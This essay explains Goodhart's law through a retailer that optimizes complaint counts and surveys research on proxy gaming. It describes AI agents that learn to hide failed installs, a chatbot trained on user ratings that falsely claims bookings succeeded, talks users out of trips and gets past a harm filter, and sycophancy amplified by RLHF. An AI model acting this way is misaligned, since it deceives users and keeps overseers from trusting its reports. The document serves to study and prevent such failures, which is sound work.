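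A broken complaint form does not fit a normal distribution. Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a normal one, because their probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a regulator that accepts only options above some proxy score and keeps raising that score. If the discrepancy between the score and the goal is independent of the goal and has a much heavier tail, the average value of the goal among the accepted options eventually falls back to what it was before any selection. The accepted options then have very high scores, but entirely because of the discrepancy. If the discrepancy is independent and has a light enough tail, and the goal has no upper limit, that average keeps rising.

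Kwa and colleagues mainly study a common safeguard in training language models. Developers reward a model for high scores from a reward model, but penalize it for departing from its original behavior, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward's errors have a heavy tail, a model can stay arbitrarily close to the original and get an arbitrarily high average reward while being no more useful than before. It only has to produce, very occasionally, an answer with an enormous undeserved score. When they sampled scores from two open reward models, most of the results looked light-tailed, so those models may not have this problem. A complaint channel is a harder case because it can fail completely.

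El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask whether the proxy still tracks the goal among the options with the best scores. If the discrepancy is normal, the correlation declines to zero, but extremely slowly. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation can become negative, so that further optimization does harm. In one of their cases, the goal lies between 0 and 1, and an option whose goal value is g and whose score clears a high bar m has an average score of

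m + (m − g) / (β − 2)

where a larger β means a thinner tail. The average is higher when g is lower. A poor option needs a larger discrepancy to clear the bar at all, and with a power law, the larger the discrepancy it needs, the further it tends to overshoot.

The paper derives a rough rule from these cases. If proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14 percent may be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. Keeping one refund system out of 30 means selecting the top 3 percent, which requires a correlation of about 0.9994. A complaint count is very unlikely to track errors that closely. The rule is meant for thick-tailed discrepancies between proxy and goal, and would be far too strict if the discrepancy were normally distributed.

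Most of these results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues say that this seems not to hold in practice, and it probably does not hold for complaints either. A refund system that closes cases without doing the work makes more errors and draws fewer complaints per error.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption. When goal and discrepancy are both normal, the share of an apparent improvement that is real is, on average,

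(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the discrepancy, and c is their covariance. With c at zero, this is the same share that Gao and colleagues give. If the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the share is always positive, so optimizing the proxy still helps.

If reporting varies more than errors do, the share can be negative. Suppose that on the logarithmic scale a is 1, b is 4, and c is −1.5 because versions with more errors also suppress more complaints. The share is then −0.25, so a version with a quarter of the usual complaints would typically make about 41 percent more errors than average, even though the example has no heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed example in which ever stronger selection drives the goal toward its lowest possible value.

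### Changing the steps on purpose

So far, head office has only chosen among versions. A causal Goodhart effect begins when head office changes something to get a better figure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a correct model of wind speeds to place windmills, but puts so many in one area that they slow the wind. This kind of effect can happen even if the regulator understood everything correctly beforehand.

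One subtype is intermediary intervention. If the goal affects the metric through an intermediate step, and the regulator sets that step directly, the metric stops responding to the goal. Errors lead to complaints through several such steps, since customers have to notice an error, resent it and object. Hiding errors and placating customers both act on these steps. So does a telephone queue, which reduces the number of people who object. These measures usually weaken the link between errors and complaints without breaking it, because some customers will notice and complain anyway.

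In metric manipulation, the regulator sets the metric directly without changing anything that leads up to it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who changes students' grades, which contributes nothing to learning and makes the grades useless as a measure of it. The equivalent for complaints is deleting them or logging them as general inquiries. The customer has still noticed the error, resented it and objected, but the records don't show a complaint.

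Steering instead changes the mix of customers who suffer errors. Both that mix and the number of errors affect the complaint count, and head office can change the mix directly by closing the accounts of people who complain often.

Past data are a poor guide to the effect of any such change. Stores with fewer complaints may well have made fewer errors for as long as the retailer has kept records. But every store used the same complaint form during that time, so the correlation cannot be used to predict what will happen to errors if head office makes the form longer.

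### Rewarding others for fewer complaints

Manheim and Garrabrant call the most familiar adversarial effect the cobra effect, after a story from colonial India that may not be true. In the story, British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras to collect it. In a cobra effect, the regulator gives an agent an incentive to improve a metric, which adds the metric to the agent's existing goals. The agent then finds and changes a cause of the metric that the regulator had not observed, or that had never varied.

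Suppose the retailer has always recorded a fifth of grievances as complaints, and head office now offers its call center a bonus for reducing complaints. The call center finds that if it asks every caller for a paper receipt, only a tenth of grievances become complaints. Complaints fall from 200 to 100. Head office concludes from its old records that errors have fallen from 5,000 to 2,500, but there are still 5,000. It could not have measured the effect of the filing rate from those records, because the filing rate had never changed.

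An agent can also exploit the regulator's choice without being offered a bonus. Suppose a software vendor knows that the retailer will buy the version with the fewest complaints, and the vendor wants to sell one that is cheap to run. It submits several versions and makes sure that the cheap ones are also the most soothing to customers. The retailer picks a cheap version, believing it is accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant call this adversarial misalignment.

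The same act can be causal or adversarial depending on who the regulator is, as Manheim and Garrabrant note in a footnote about the teacher who changes grades. The effect is causal if the teacher is the regulator, but adversarial if the school is the regulator and the teacher is its agent. Likewise, lengthening a complaint form is causal when head office does it and adversarial when the call center does it to earn a bonus.

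An AI system could also be the agent. In 2022, Gao and colleagues left adversarial effects out of their experiments because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy. Current models are strong enough, as some service agents showed by lying to customers in KnownLieBench. *Embedded Agency* adds that nobody has to plan such behavior, because a large enough search among possible systems is bound to include some that use adversarial strategies, and selection may favor them.

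### Matching routes to effects

The examples in this table are hypothetical. In the regressional and extremal columns, head office only chooses among versions. In the causal column, it makes a change itself, and in the adversarial column, someone else makes a change for their own reasons.

| Route | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding errors | The version with the fewest complaints happens to word its failures vaguely | The version with almost no complaints reports every refund as paid | Head office stops telling customers why it refused a refund | A model that earns reward for low complaints learns to report refunds it never made |
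| Adding friction | The winning version happens to mention the complaint page less often | The winning version has a broken complaint form | Head office replaces the online form with a telephone queue | A call center with a complaint bonus starts asking for paper receipts |
| Placating or persuading | The winning version happens to apologize more warmly | No clear example, since some customers will reject any apology or explanation | Head office offers a $5 voucher to anyone who objects | A model that earns reward for low complaints learns to invent policies |
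| Steering | The winning version happened to have more uncomplaining customers in its trial | The winning version works only in an app, and most people who complain have left | Head office closes the accounts of frequent complainers | A store manager with a complaint bonus shifts errors onto customers who rarely object |

Every route appears in at least three columns, so no route matches only one kind of Goodhart effect. For example, the complaint form may have become harder to use because of an unlucky choice of version, a software fault, a decision at head office or a call center's bonus. Knowing that customers faced more friction is therefore not enough to tell how it arose.

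The cell for persuasion and extremal effects is empty because persuasion alone is unlikely to bring complaints close to zero. A system that could persuade nearly everyone would belong there. The regressional example for steering is weaker than the others. If a version did well only because its trial included customers who rarely complain, the advantage will disappear when the retailer uses it for all customers.

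The same practice can move between categories in the table over time. Head office may start by choosing a version whose messages happen to be vague. When somebody works out why complaints fell, head office may ask the developers for vaguer messages, and later give them a bonus for reducing complaints. Customers would experience much the same thing throughout.

### What the kind of effect means for the remedy

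If head office chose a misleading version by accident, longer trials, a correction for luck and an audit of the winning version would fix most of the problem. The audit may need to cover only a few hundred decisions, since only one version needs checking. A general ban on vague messages would help little.

Longer trials don't help when a complaint form is broken, because the form will record no complaints however long the trial lasts. Head office should instead examine any version whose result is far better than the rest before adopting it, and should select less aggressively. *Embedded Agency* describes a formal way to limit selection, called quantilization. The regulator starts with a set of options that it trusts on average, discards all but the top fraction by proxy score, and chooses at random from what remains. If the proxy overrates the original options by an average of c, it overrates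 the chosen option by an average of at most c divided by that fraction.

Suppose one of 1,000 versions is broken and has the lowest count. Head office would be certain to pick it by always taking the lowest count, but would have only a 1 percent chance of picking it by choosing at random from the 100 with the lowest counts. The random choice would usually miss the best working version, however. Head office would also need some reason to trust the original 1,000, and quantilization does not provide one.

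Before head office itself makes a change, such as introducing a new form or a voucher, it should decide how it will measure errors without using complaints. It could also give responsibility for the complaint channel to people who are not judged by the complaint count.

Bonuses are the hardest case, because an agent that loses one method can look for another. If head office restores the original form, the call center may turn to vouchers, and if head office bans vouchers, the call center may log complaints as inquiries. Removing the bonus, or basing it on audits the call center cannot influence, is more effective. For an AI system, the equivalent is to take complaint counts out of the reward.

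*Embedded Agency* suggests that as optimization becomes more powerful, regressional effects tend to appear first, followed roughly in order by causal, extremal and adversarial ones. If so, a retailer that can run proper trials of its refund system still has little evidence that the complaint count would be a safe training target for a much more capable system.

### Disputes about the categories

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a blog post criticizing Garrabrant's original scheme, argues that regressional effects are not really examples of Goodhart's law. The law is about measures that get worse once they become targets, but in the regressional case the measure was already imperfect and gets no worse. Someone who picks basketball players by height will not get the best player, but taller players are still better on average.

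The objection is persuasive when the noise is pure luck. Head office got a better refund system by choosing the version with 160 complaints, and its only possible mistake was to treat the whole advantage as real. No step between errors and complaints changed, so the retailer took none of the four routes. The objection is much weaker when the winning version differs in a lasting way, such as by describing its failures vaguely. Customers then notice fewer of the errors because head office used complaints as a target.

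The same post calls the adversarial category too broad and suggests subdividing it, for instance by separating agents that corrupt the information a regulator receives from agents that respond to badly designed incentives. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024), a student project from Stanford, objects that the category does not belong beside the other three, since an adversary can use any of them. It therefore lists the mechanisms separately from whether anyone exploits them. Manheim conceded much of this in a reply to the blog post. He wrote that a single agent could also produce any failure that involves several agents, but that conflicting goals or poor coordination cause the failure when several are involved.

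These critics seem right about the logic. The adversarial column is defined by who brought about a change and why, while the other three are defined by how it came about. A call center, for example, might get its bonus by choosing among scripts or by rewriting them. The column is still worth keeping for complaints because the remedy is so different. Head office can correct its own mistake once it finds it, but a call center with a bonus has a reason to keep head office from finding the problem.

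*A Model of Goodhart's Law* also divides causal effects into tampering, where the agent changes how the proxy relates to the goal, and generalization, where outside changes alter that relationship. Outside changes are common with complaints. For example, AI tools that write complaints raise the filing rate even at a company that has changed nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as something that optimization causes, so their scheme excludes outside changes. A company comparing this year's complaints with last year's still has to account for them.

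People who accept the four categories still disagree about where cases belong. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* considers a well-meaning manager who takes agreement as a sign of good reasoning, notices that people agree more when the manager has more power, and so seeks more power. The author classed this as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again. A case in which a manager finds that customers complain less when staff are stern with them is similarly hard to classify. Being stern is an intervention, so for the manager the effect is causal. If staff also keep complaints from the manager to protect themselves, there is also an adversarial effect. Manheim and Garrabrant expect the effects to occur together, so a case can have more than one label.

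Other disagreements come from different definitions. Gao and colleagues count an effect as causal even when nobody intervenes. In their example, a reward model learns to prefer long answers because informative answers tend to be long, and selection then produces answers that are longer but not better. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, this would be regressional or extremal. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) calls an effect extremal when more optimization makes the real outcome worse, and includes 2,243 runs in which AI agents passed an automatic check with hollow code. Under the older definitions, many of those runs could equally be metric manipulation. Counts of "extremal" or "causal" failures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers define the terms the same way.

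Persuasion fits the scheme least well. *Embedded Agency* discusses a system that is meant to satisfy human preferences but instead changes them to be easier to satisfy, for example with a drug that makes people want only the drug. It suggests that this could be an extremal effect, a causal one or a fifth kind. Persuading customers that they have no grievance is a milder version of this. It lowers the complaint count, and it would also lower the number of grievances in any survey that asked the same customers whether the company had treated them fairly. Because the system has altered the customers' own judgment, a check on persuasion has to compare decisions with the rules.

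Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* sets out a rival classification, crediting its ideas to a collaborator, Justin. It traces every Goodhart problem to a mistake about cause and effect. The regulator may be wrong about which things affect which, about the form of the relationship or about how the random factors behave. Why it was wrong is a separate question, and one possible answer is that its own action made a previously accurate model inaccurate. This describes a head office that shortens its refund messages to save customers time and does not foresee that they will notice fewer errors. But a manager who adds a telephone queue to reduce complaints, knowing exactly what it will do, makes no such mistake. The only people mistaken about cause and effect are those who read the resulting fall in complaints as a sign of fewer errors.

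## Formal models of when each route pays

A manager who knows that a telephone queue deters complaints without reducing errors may still add one, because it can be the cheapest way to reduce complaints. The formula for complaints shows when it is.

### The cheapest cut

Excluding unfounded complaints, the number of complaints is N × e × n × g × f, so a 10 percent cut in any factor cuts complaints by 10 percent. Steering also reduces complaints in the same way, by lowering the average filing rate. Some of the retailer's customers file complaints for 30 percent of their grievances, and the others for 10 percent. If the first group's share of the retailer's decisions falls from 50 to 40 percent, the average filing rate falls from 20 to 18 percent, which is also a 10 percent cut.

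An organization that cares only about the count will therefore buy each further cut wherever it costs least. Let c_e(x) be the cost of the next small proportional cut in errors once the organization has already cut them by x. Define c_n, c_g, c_f and c_s in the same way for noticing, grievances, filing and steering. The organization will get the whole of a cut X from preventing errors only if

c_e(x) ≤ the smallest of c_n(0), c_g(0), c_f(0) and c_s(0), for every x up to X

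When this condition holds, the complaint count works as a proxy for errors. Cost here means everything the organization takes into account, including fines, lost customers and any reluctance to mislead people, minus whatever it saves by making fewer errors.

Error prevention is often the cheaper way to reduce complaints at first, but not later. Suppose the retailer can cut errors by a tenth for $5,000, and each further cut of a tenth costs twice as much as the last. Lengthening the telephone queue cuts the filing rate by a tenth for $15,000 each time. The retailer needs seven such cuts to halve its complaints. It makes the first two through error prevention, for $5,000 and $10,000, and the other five through the queue, because a third cut in errors would cost $20,000. Complaints fall by 52 percent and errors by 19 percent, at a total cost of $90,000. Making all seven cuts through error prevention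 would have cost $635,000.

Unfounded complaints make error prevention a less effective way to reduce total complaints. When 190 of the retailer's 390 complaints are unfounded, preventing a tenth of its errors lowers the total by only about 5 percent, while a queue that deters a tenth of all complainers lowers it by 10 percent. Error prevention is then the cheaper route only if preventing a tenth of errors costs less than about half as much as deterring a tenth of complainers.

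The most accurate organizations may be the most tempted to reduce complaints without reducing errors. A retailer with a 5 percent error rate can cut errors by a tenth by fixing its most common mistakes. At 0.1 percent, the remaining errors are probably odd cases with little in common, while the queue still reduces complaints just as well. For an AI system in training, the equivalent of the retailer's expense is how hard a change is to find and how much reward the system gives up elsewhere by making it.

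Researchers have modeled each of the four routes separately. Few of them were studying complaint counts, but their models explain why a system might lose little by taking one of these routes, or even gain from it.

### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's choices between two outputs, then train the AI model to score highly on it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when those people see only part of what the AI model did.

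They assume that an evaluator forms a belief about what happened from the visible record, and tends to prefer the output with the higher expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, and if the same events always leave the same record, RLHF then rewards how good an outcome looks. By definition,

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

When the behavior that looks best isn't the best, it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best behavior. Lang and colleagues' main theorem states that it must therefore raise the overestimate, which they call "deceptive inflation", lower the underestimate, which they call "overjustification", or do both. Overjustification means sacrificing real value to make a good impression. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail and leaves no time to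 plan the next steps.

In one of the paper's worked cases, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can suppress any error message by adding a few characters to its command, and the log then looks as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers. The table uses the paper's values, with an extra penalty of 5 for hiding a failure. "Suspicion" is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log does not mention CUDA.

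| What the agent did after installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value at 30% suspicion | Apparent value at 60% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed CUDA | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Stopped | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| Failed and logged the error | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Failed and hid the error | −9 | −2 | −5 |

At 30 percent suspicion, a hidden failure looks better than an open one, so training teaches the agent to hide failures, but at 60 percent it looks worse, and the agent learns to log them. The switch comes at a suspicion of 5 / (5 + r), where r is the penalty for hiding. Here r is 5, so the switch comes at 50 percent. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on this task, the agents' behavior switched at exactly the level given by the formula.

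The 5 in the numerator is how much worse an open failure is than stopping. If it were 15, the threshold would rise to 75 percent. So evaluators who penalize visible failures more harshly also have to be more suspicious of silence, or they will train the agent to hide its failures.

Suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the installation has only a 20 percent chance of success. Trying it is then worth −1 on average, and the agent should stop after the drivers. But at 60 percent suspicion, the evaluator scores stopping at −5 because it mistakes the missing log entry for a concealed failure. The agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just so the log shows an attempt.

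One possible remedy is to give the training algorithm information about what the evaluator sees and believes. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases where ordinary RLHF had gone wrong, and the modified training found the best behavior in three, one of them by luck. The remedy can fail because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can show that the evaluator would object to the suppression.

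In the model, evaluators' suspicion stays fixed however often the agent hides a failure, whereas an ideally rational evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaved would not be fooled on average. This suggests that hiding failures works best on people who use a system only once or who seldom find out what happened. A weekly customer whose refunds keep failing to arrive will become suspicious. Lang and colleagues also leave out agents that describe their own results, so their model covers a suppressed error message but not the false claims of success that Advani found in customer-service agents.

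### Customer service in tiers

In the table above, hiding a failure is worthwhile only if the benefit outweighs a penalty, but friction can itself increase profit. Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, model a company whose first-level agents can offer only limited compensation. A dissatisfied customer who wants more has to take the claim to a manager, which takes extra time and is annoying. Their main result is that a company can make more profit with these tiers than without them.

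Suppose 1,000 customers call about refunds that a retailer wrongly refused. It owes $30 each to 600 of them and $100 each to the other 400. If the first agent can pay in full, the retailer pays $58,000. Now suppose the first agent can offer only $10, and each customer would pay $25 to avoid the hassle of reaching a manager. The customers owed $30 would gain only $20 more by going further, so they take the $10. The others persist and get their $100. The retailer now pays $46,000, saving $12,000 without fixing how it decides refunds. If it logs a complaint only when a case reaches a manager, it also records 400 complaints instead of 1,000.

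The hurdle also stops some dishonest claims. A caller who invents a $100 claim and sees a 20 percent chance of fooling the manager expects to gain $20, which is not worth $25 of hassle. *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes 2016), an early version of the work, described the company's problem as paying as little as possible while honoring legitimate complaints. In the retailer's case, though, the honest caller with $30 at stake drops out for the same reason as the dishonest one, because the hassle outweighs the expected gain.

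Hassle is a greater burden for some customers than for others. Suppose several customers are each owed $30. If reaching a manager costs some of them only $15, they will persist and get the full refund, while others with the same claim settle for $10. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), an account of the research for general readers, cites evidence that women, African Americans and Latinos may face higher hassle costs, and infers that they will receive lower payouts on average. It also describes an Indian call center, working for a seller of language courses, whose first-level agents could not give any refunds. They told customers who insisted on a refund to call the American headquarters during business hours.

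The company in this model is trying to save money rather than reduce a complaint count. In terms of the cheapest cut, c_f is negative, so the company would add friction even if nobody measured complaints, and a complaint target gives it a second reason to do so.

Whether frustrating customers pays depends largely on whether they stay. If each of the 600 who gave up would have brought in another $100 of profit over the years, losing 120 of them wipes out the retailer's saving. MSI's *Customer Frustration by Design?* notes that deliberate frustration can damage a company's reputation and eventually its profits. But according to the account for general readers, companies with few competitors can get away with alienating people. It cites a survey in which Americans were most frustrated with airlines and with internet, cable and telephone providers. That fits the model, but these services are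 also complicated and go wrong in many ways, so their customers might be frustrated anyway.

The researchers interviewed call-center managers, but Zhu told the Star Tribune in *"Your call is important to us"* that they had relied on anecdotes and published reports and had not measured customer service across industries themselves. The model therefore gives a reason tiers can be profitable, but it doesn't estimate how many companies use them for that purpose.

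### Officials who give way

An official can avoid complaints by giving people what they ask for, whether or not they are entitled to it. Prendergast derives the condition under which this is the safer choice. In the model, an official correctly judges whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit with probability q. The applicant knows the truth but wants the benefit either way, so he complains only if she wrongly refuses him. Her superior investigates a share r_c of complaints and a share r_n of the cases in which she granted the benefit, and penalizes her for any error he finds.

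Suppose she believes that an applicant does not qualify. If she refuses, her chance of a penalty is (1 − q) × r_c, because she has to be wrong and the superior has to follow up the complaint. If she grants the benefit anyway, it is q × r_n, because she is probably making an error but nobody will report it. She will refuse honestly only if

(1 − q) × r_c ≤ q × r_n

A superior who weighs only the cost of each investigation against the errors it corrects may fail to meet this condition. He investigates complaints heavily because every complaint in the model is justified, and he investigates few grants because most are correct. In Prendergast's main example, where the cost of investigating rises with the square of the share investigated, he investigates every complaint and a share 1 − q of grants. If q is 0.8, an honest refusal carries a 20 percent risk of a penalty, compared with 16 percent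 for giving way, and giving way is safer at any q below 1.

Granting every application can eliminate complaints while greatly increasing errors. Suppose an official believes that 1,000 applicants do not qualify, and she is right about 800 of them. If she refuses them all, she makes 200 errors and her office receives 200 complaints, whereas if she grants them all, she makes 800 errors and her office receives no complaints.

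To keep her honest, the superior has to make refusing less risky for her and granting riskier. The best compromise in this example is to investigate about 95 percent of complaints and 24 percent of grants, which makes both risks 19 percent. If her judgment were barely better than a coin toss (q = 0.53), he would have to ignore almost 30 percent of complaints, even though all of them were justified. He might also make her wait longer before deciding, so that she is surer of her refusals. An agency that seems slow and unresponsive may therefore be protecting its officials' willingness to refuse, though Prendergast does not excuse all bureaucratic failings this way.

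The temptation is weaker where superiors can easily see what an employee has given away. A car dealer who gives a Mercedes to someone who paid for a Toyota leaves the inventory one Mercedes short. A cinema employee who lets a 14-year-old into an adult film leaves no trace, because the ticket sale looks normal.

Prendergast's least realistic assumption is that only the applicant can complain. A crime victim, for example, may well object when the police let a suspect go. The model fits best where the people an error harms do not know about it or are too scattered to object, as when an office pays unemployment benefits to someone who does not qualify. Prendergast's study of the Los Angeles police gives the prediction some support.

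### Rewarding agreement

A chatbot user with a mistaken belief is in a similar position to Prendergast's applicant. The user likes to hear that the belief is right and will seldom give a bad rating to an answer that says so. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on human preferences increases sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice.

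In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β measures how strongly training favors answers with higher rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 40 percent of the time. If every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1 and every correction earns 0, the model will agree 64 percent of the time after training with β = 1, and 83 percent with β = 2. If the original model agreed only 1 percent of the time, training with β = 1 would raise that to just under 3 percent, so a model that already strongly favors the correction changes little.

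In general, sycophancy on a given question rises if the average of e^(β × reward) is higher among agreeing answers than among corrections. When β is small, this amounts to comparing the average rewards. When β is large, a few answers with extreme rewards can decide the result. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while 99 in 100 agreeing answers get 0 and the other gets 10. Agreement has a much lower average reward, so training with β = 0.1 makes it slightly rarer. With β = 1, the model will agree 98 percent of the time. A developer who tested only light training would see sycophancy fall and have no warning that stronger training would increase it.

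The rewards come from people's choices between answers. If the reward model can represent those choices exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections whenever the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over all pairs of the two, are above zero. This average can be negative even when people usually prefer agreement. Suppose people prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, where that answer is absurd. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, and light training reduces sycophancy.

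Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took questions to which a user had attached a wrong answer or a challenge, generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher on average and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

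Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that is negative, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(β × reward) for agreeing answers and corrections. In the first example λ is 1, which cancels the advantage of agreement and leaves the model agreeing 40 percent of the time, as it did before training. The penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but it does not remove sycophancy that was already there.

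Shapira and colleagues derive this correction without testing it, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The correction is difficult to apply because the developer has to know which user beliefs are false and which answers endorse them. A model trained with this penalty may also learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as by choosing only the facts that support the user. The theory also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, which real training lacks.

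### Changing the population

A system that predicts which articles people will click on can improve its score by predicting better or by driving away the people whose clicks are hard to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that gain in the second way, by changing the population they face.

The same arithmetic applies to complaints. The retailer receives 3 complaints per 1,000 decisions from one group of customers and 1 per 1,000 from the other. Suppose a fifth of the first group leaves each year, perhaps because the system's replies to objections are curt, and nobody replaces them. After five years the retailer's complaint rate has fallen by a quarter, from 2 per 1,000 to about 1.5, while its error rate is still 5 percent.

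Being curt with a customer brings no immediate benefit and may even provoke a complaint, so a system that learns only from the outcome of the current decision has no reason to do it. Krueger and colleagues tested whether such short-sightedness is a reliable safeguard. A learner chooses in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. Since the researchers rewarded it only for the current round, it should defect, and ordinary learners almost always did.

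The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, a common method that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate had better scores at each replacement, because they benefited from their own earlier choices. With large populations, cooperation often took over, although the reward for each round had not changed. Similarly, a retailer could train its refund system to optimize only for the current customer, then keep the versions with the fewest complaints each quarter, and so select for versions that drive complainers away.

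Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner and also changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. But they designed the simulated users to become less loyal when they saw articles that did not interest them, so the mix would have shifted under any recommender. The experiment shows that a training method can speed up such a shift, not that real users would leave in this way.

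They tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from a change it had made. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### From an incentive to behavior

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three claims about an incentive. It is "present" if a behavior would improve the score. It is "revealed" to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would adopt the behavior more often than by chance. It is "pursued" if the learner does adopt it. For example, a refund system would record fewer complaints if it drove complainers away, so the incentive to do so is present. Whether it is revealed depends on how the retailer trains and selects its systems. Even if it is revealed, the system may not pursue it, because it may find an easier way to improve its score.

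A formal model can prove that an incentive exists under its assumptions. If it also describes learning precisely enough, it can predict that an ideal learner would act on that incentive, as Lang and colleagues' model does for the agent that hides failures. It cannot establish that a particular company or AI system acts on the incentive. For example, a call center may have tiers because its founders copied another company, and its queues may be long because calls arrive at random.

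Observation has the opposite weakness. A system that does not hide its failures may have no incentive to, or may not yet have had enough training to learn how. A system that does hide them may do so because of an accident of its design rather than in response to how its owners judge it.

The models are most useful for predicting what should change when the incentive changes. If Prendergast is right, officials will refuse fewer people once their superiors start taking complaints more seriously. If Lang and colleagues are right, an agent will stop hiding failures when its evaluators become suspicious enough of a silent log. Researchers can test these predictions by changing the incentive or by studying an institution that has already changed it.

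## Experiments on AI systems rewarded for user approval

Researchers can change an AI model's incentives through training and compare the result with the original model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to earn a thumbs up from users and avoid a thumbs down. A thumbs down is a recorded complaint, so this comes close to training a system to reduce complaints.

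### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Such ratings are useful to companies for training because they are free, unlike the judgments of paid annotators, and show what each user likes. But users rate one answer at a time, whereas standard RLHF needs people to compare two. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad.

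The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. In each round, it talked with simulated users played by another language model. The researchers then trained the chatbot toward the conversations these users rated especially high and away from those they rated especially low, and began the next round with the new version. They continued until user satisfaction stopped rising.

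The experiments used four settings. In the therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked replies that encouraged them. In the political setting, users liked replies that agreed with their opinions. In the advice setting, users wondered whether to try something for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. In the booking setting, users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see.

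The original chatbot caused little harm in most of these conversations. KTO never provided a more popular reply for it to copy, so it could find one only through random variation in its own answers. Even so, harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. The chatbot encouraged violence, theft and drug use, sometimes with practical tips. It also left out the risks of smoking and agreed with political views, however extreme.

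In the booking setting, users tended to give the chatbot a bad rating when it mentioned the error, so it learned three ways to avoid doing so. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Sometimes it acted as if it had not yet tried to book and asked for more details.

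All three lower the noticing rate, because the user never learns that the tool failed. Casting doubt on the trip is also a form of persuasion, since a user who no longer wants a ticket has no reason to object to not getting one. Asking for more details stalls the user. The conversations had only two steps, so they ended before the user could find out there was no ticket. A real traveler would find out eventually, perhaps at the airport, and might be much angrier than if the chatbot had admitted the error. The simulated users gave their ratings during the conversation, so this later anger did not affect the training.

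### Filtering out the lies

One apparent remedy is to remove dishonest conversations before training on the rest. Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto harmful ones. They tried having it judge the conversations with a simple question about harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale. They also tried training the chatbot to avoid the vetoed replies instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly the best.

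In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to claim false successes. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed. Blocking one way of winning approval can therefore lead a system to learn another. The filter kept lies from winning approval, but it didn't make honesty more rewarding, because a chatbot that admitted the error still got a bad rating.

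This substitution occurred in one of the four settings. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught much of the harmful behavior, but the chatbot learned from borderline conversations that passed the filter and went on to produce plainly harmful replies. Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to measure most of the behaviors they reported, so any manipulation too subtle for it to recognize could have escaped both the filter and the measurements.

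They also mixed examples from two public safety datasets into the training data. The chatbot remained harmful in the therapy setting even when these examples made up 75 percent of the data, but its scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity improved. Without the safety data, the trained chatbots still often scored no worse on these tests than the original. A developer who relied on the tests would have seen high user satisfaction and no sign of a problem.

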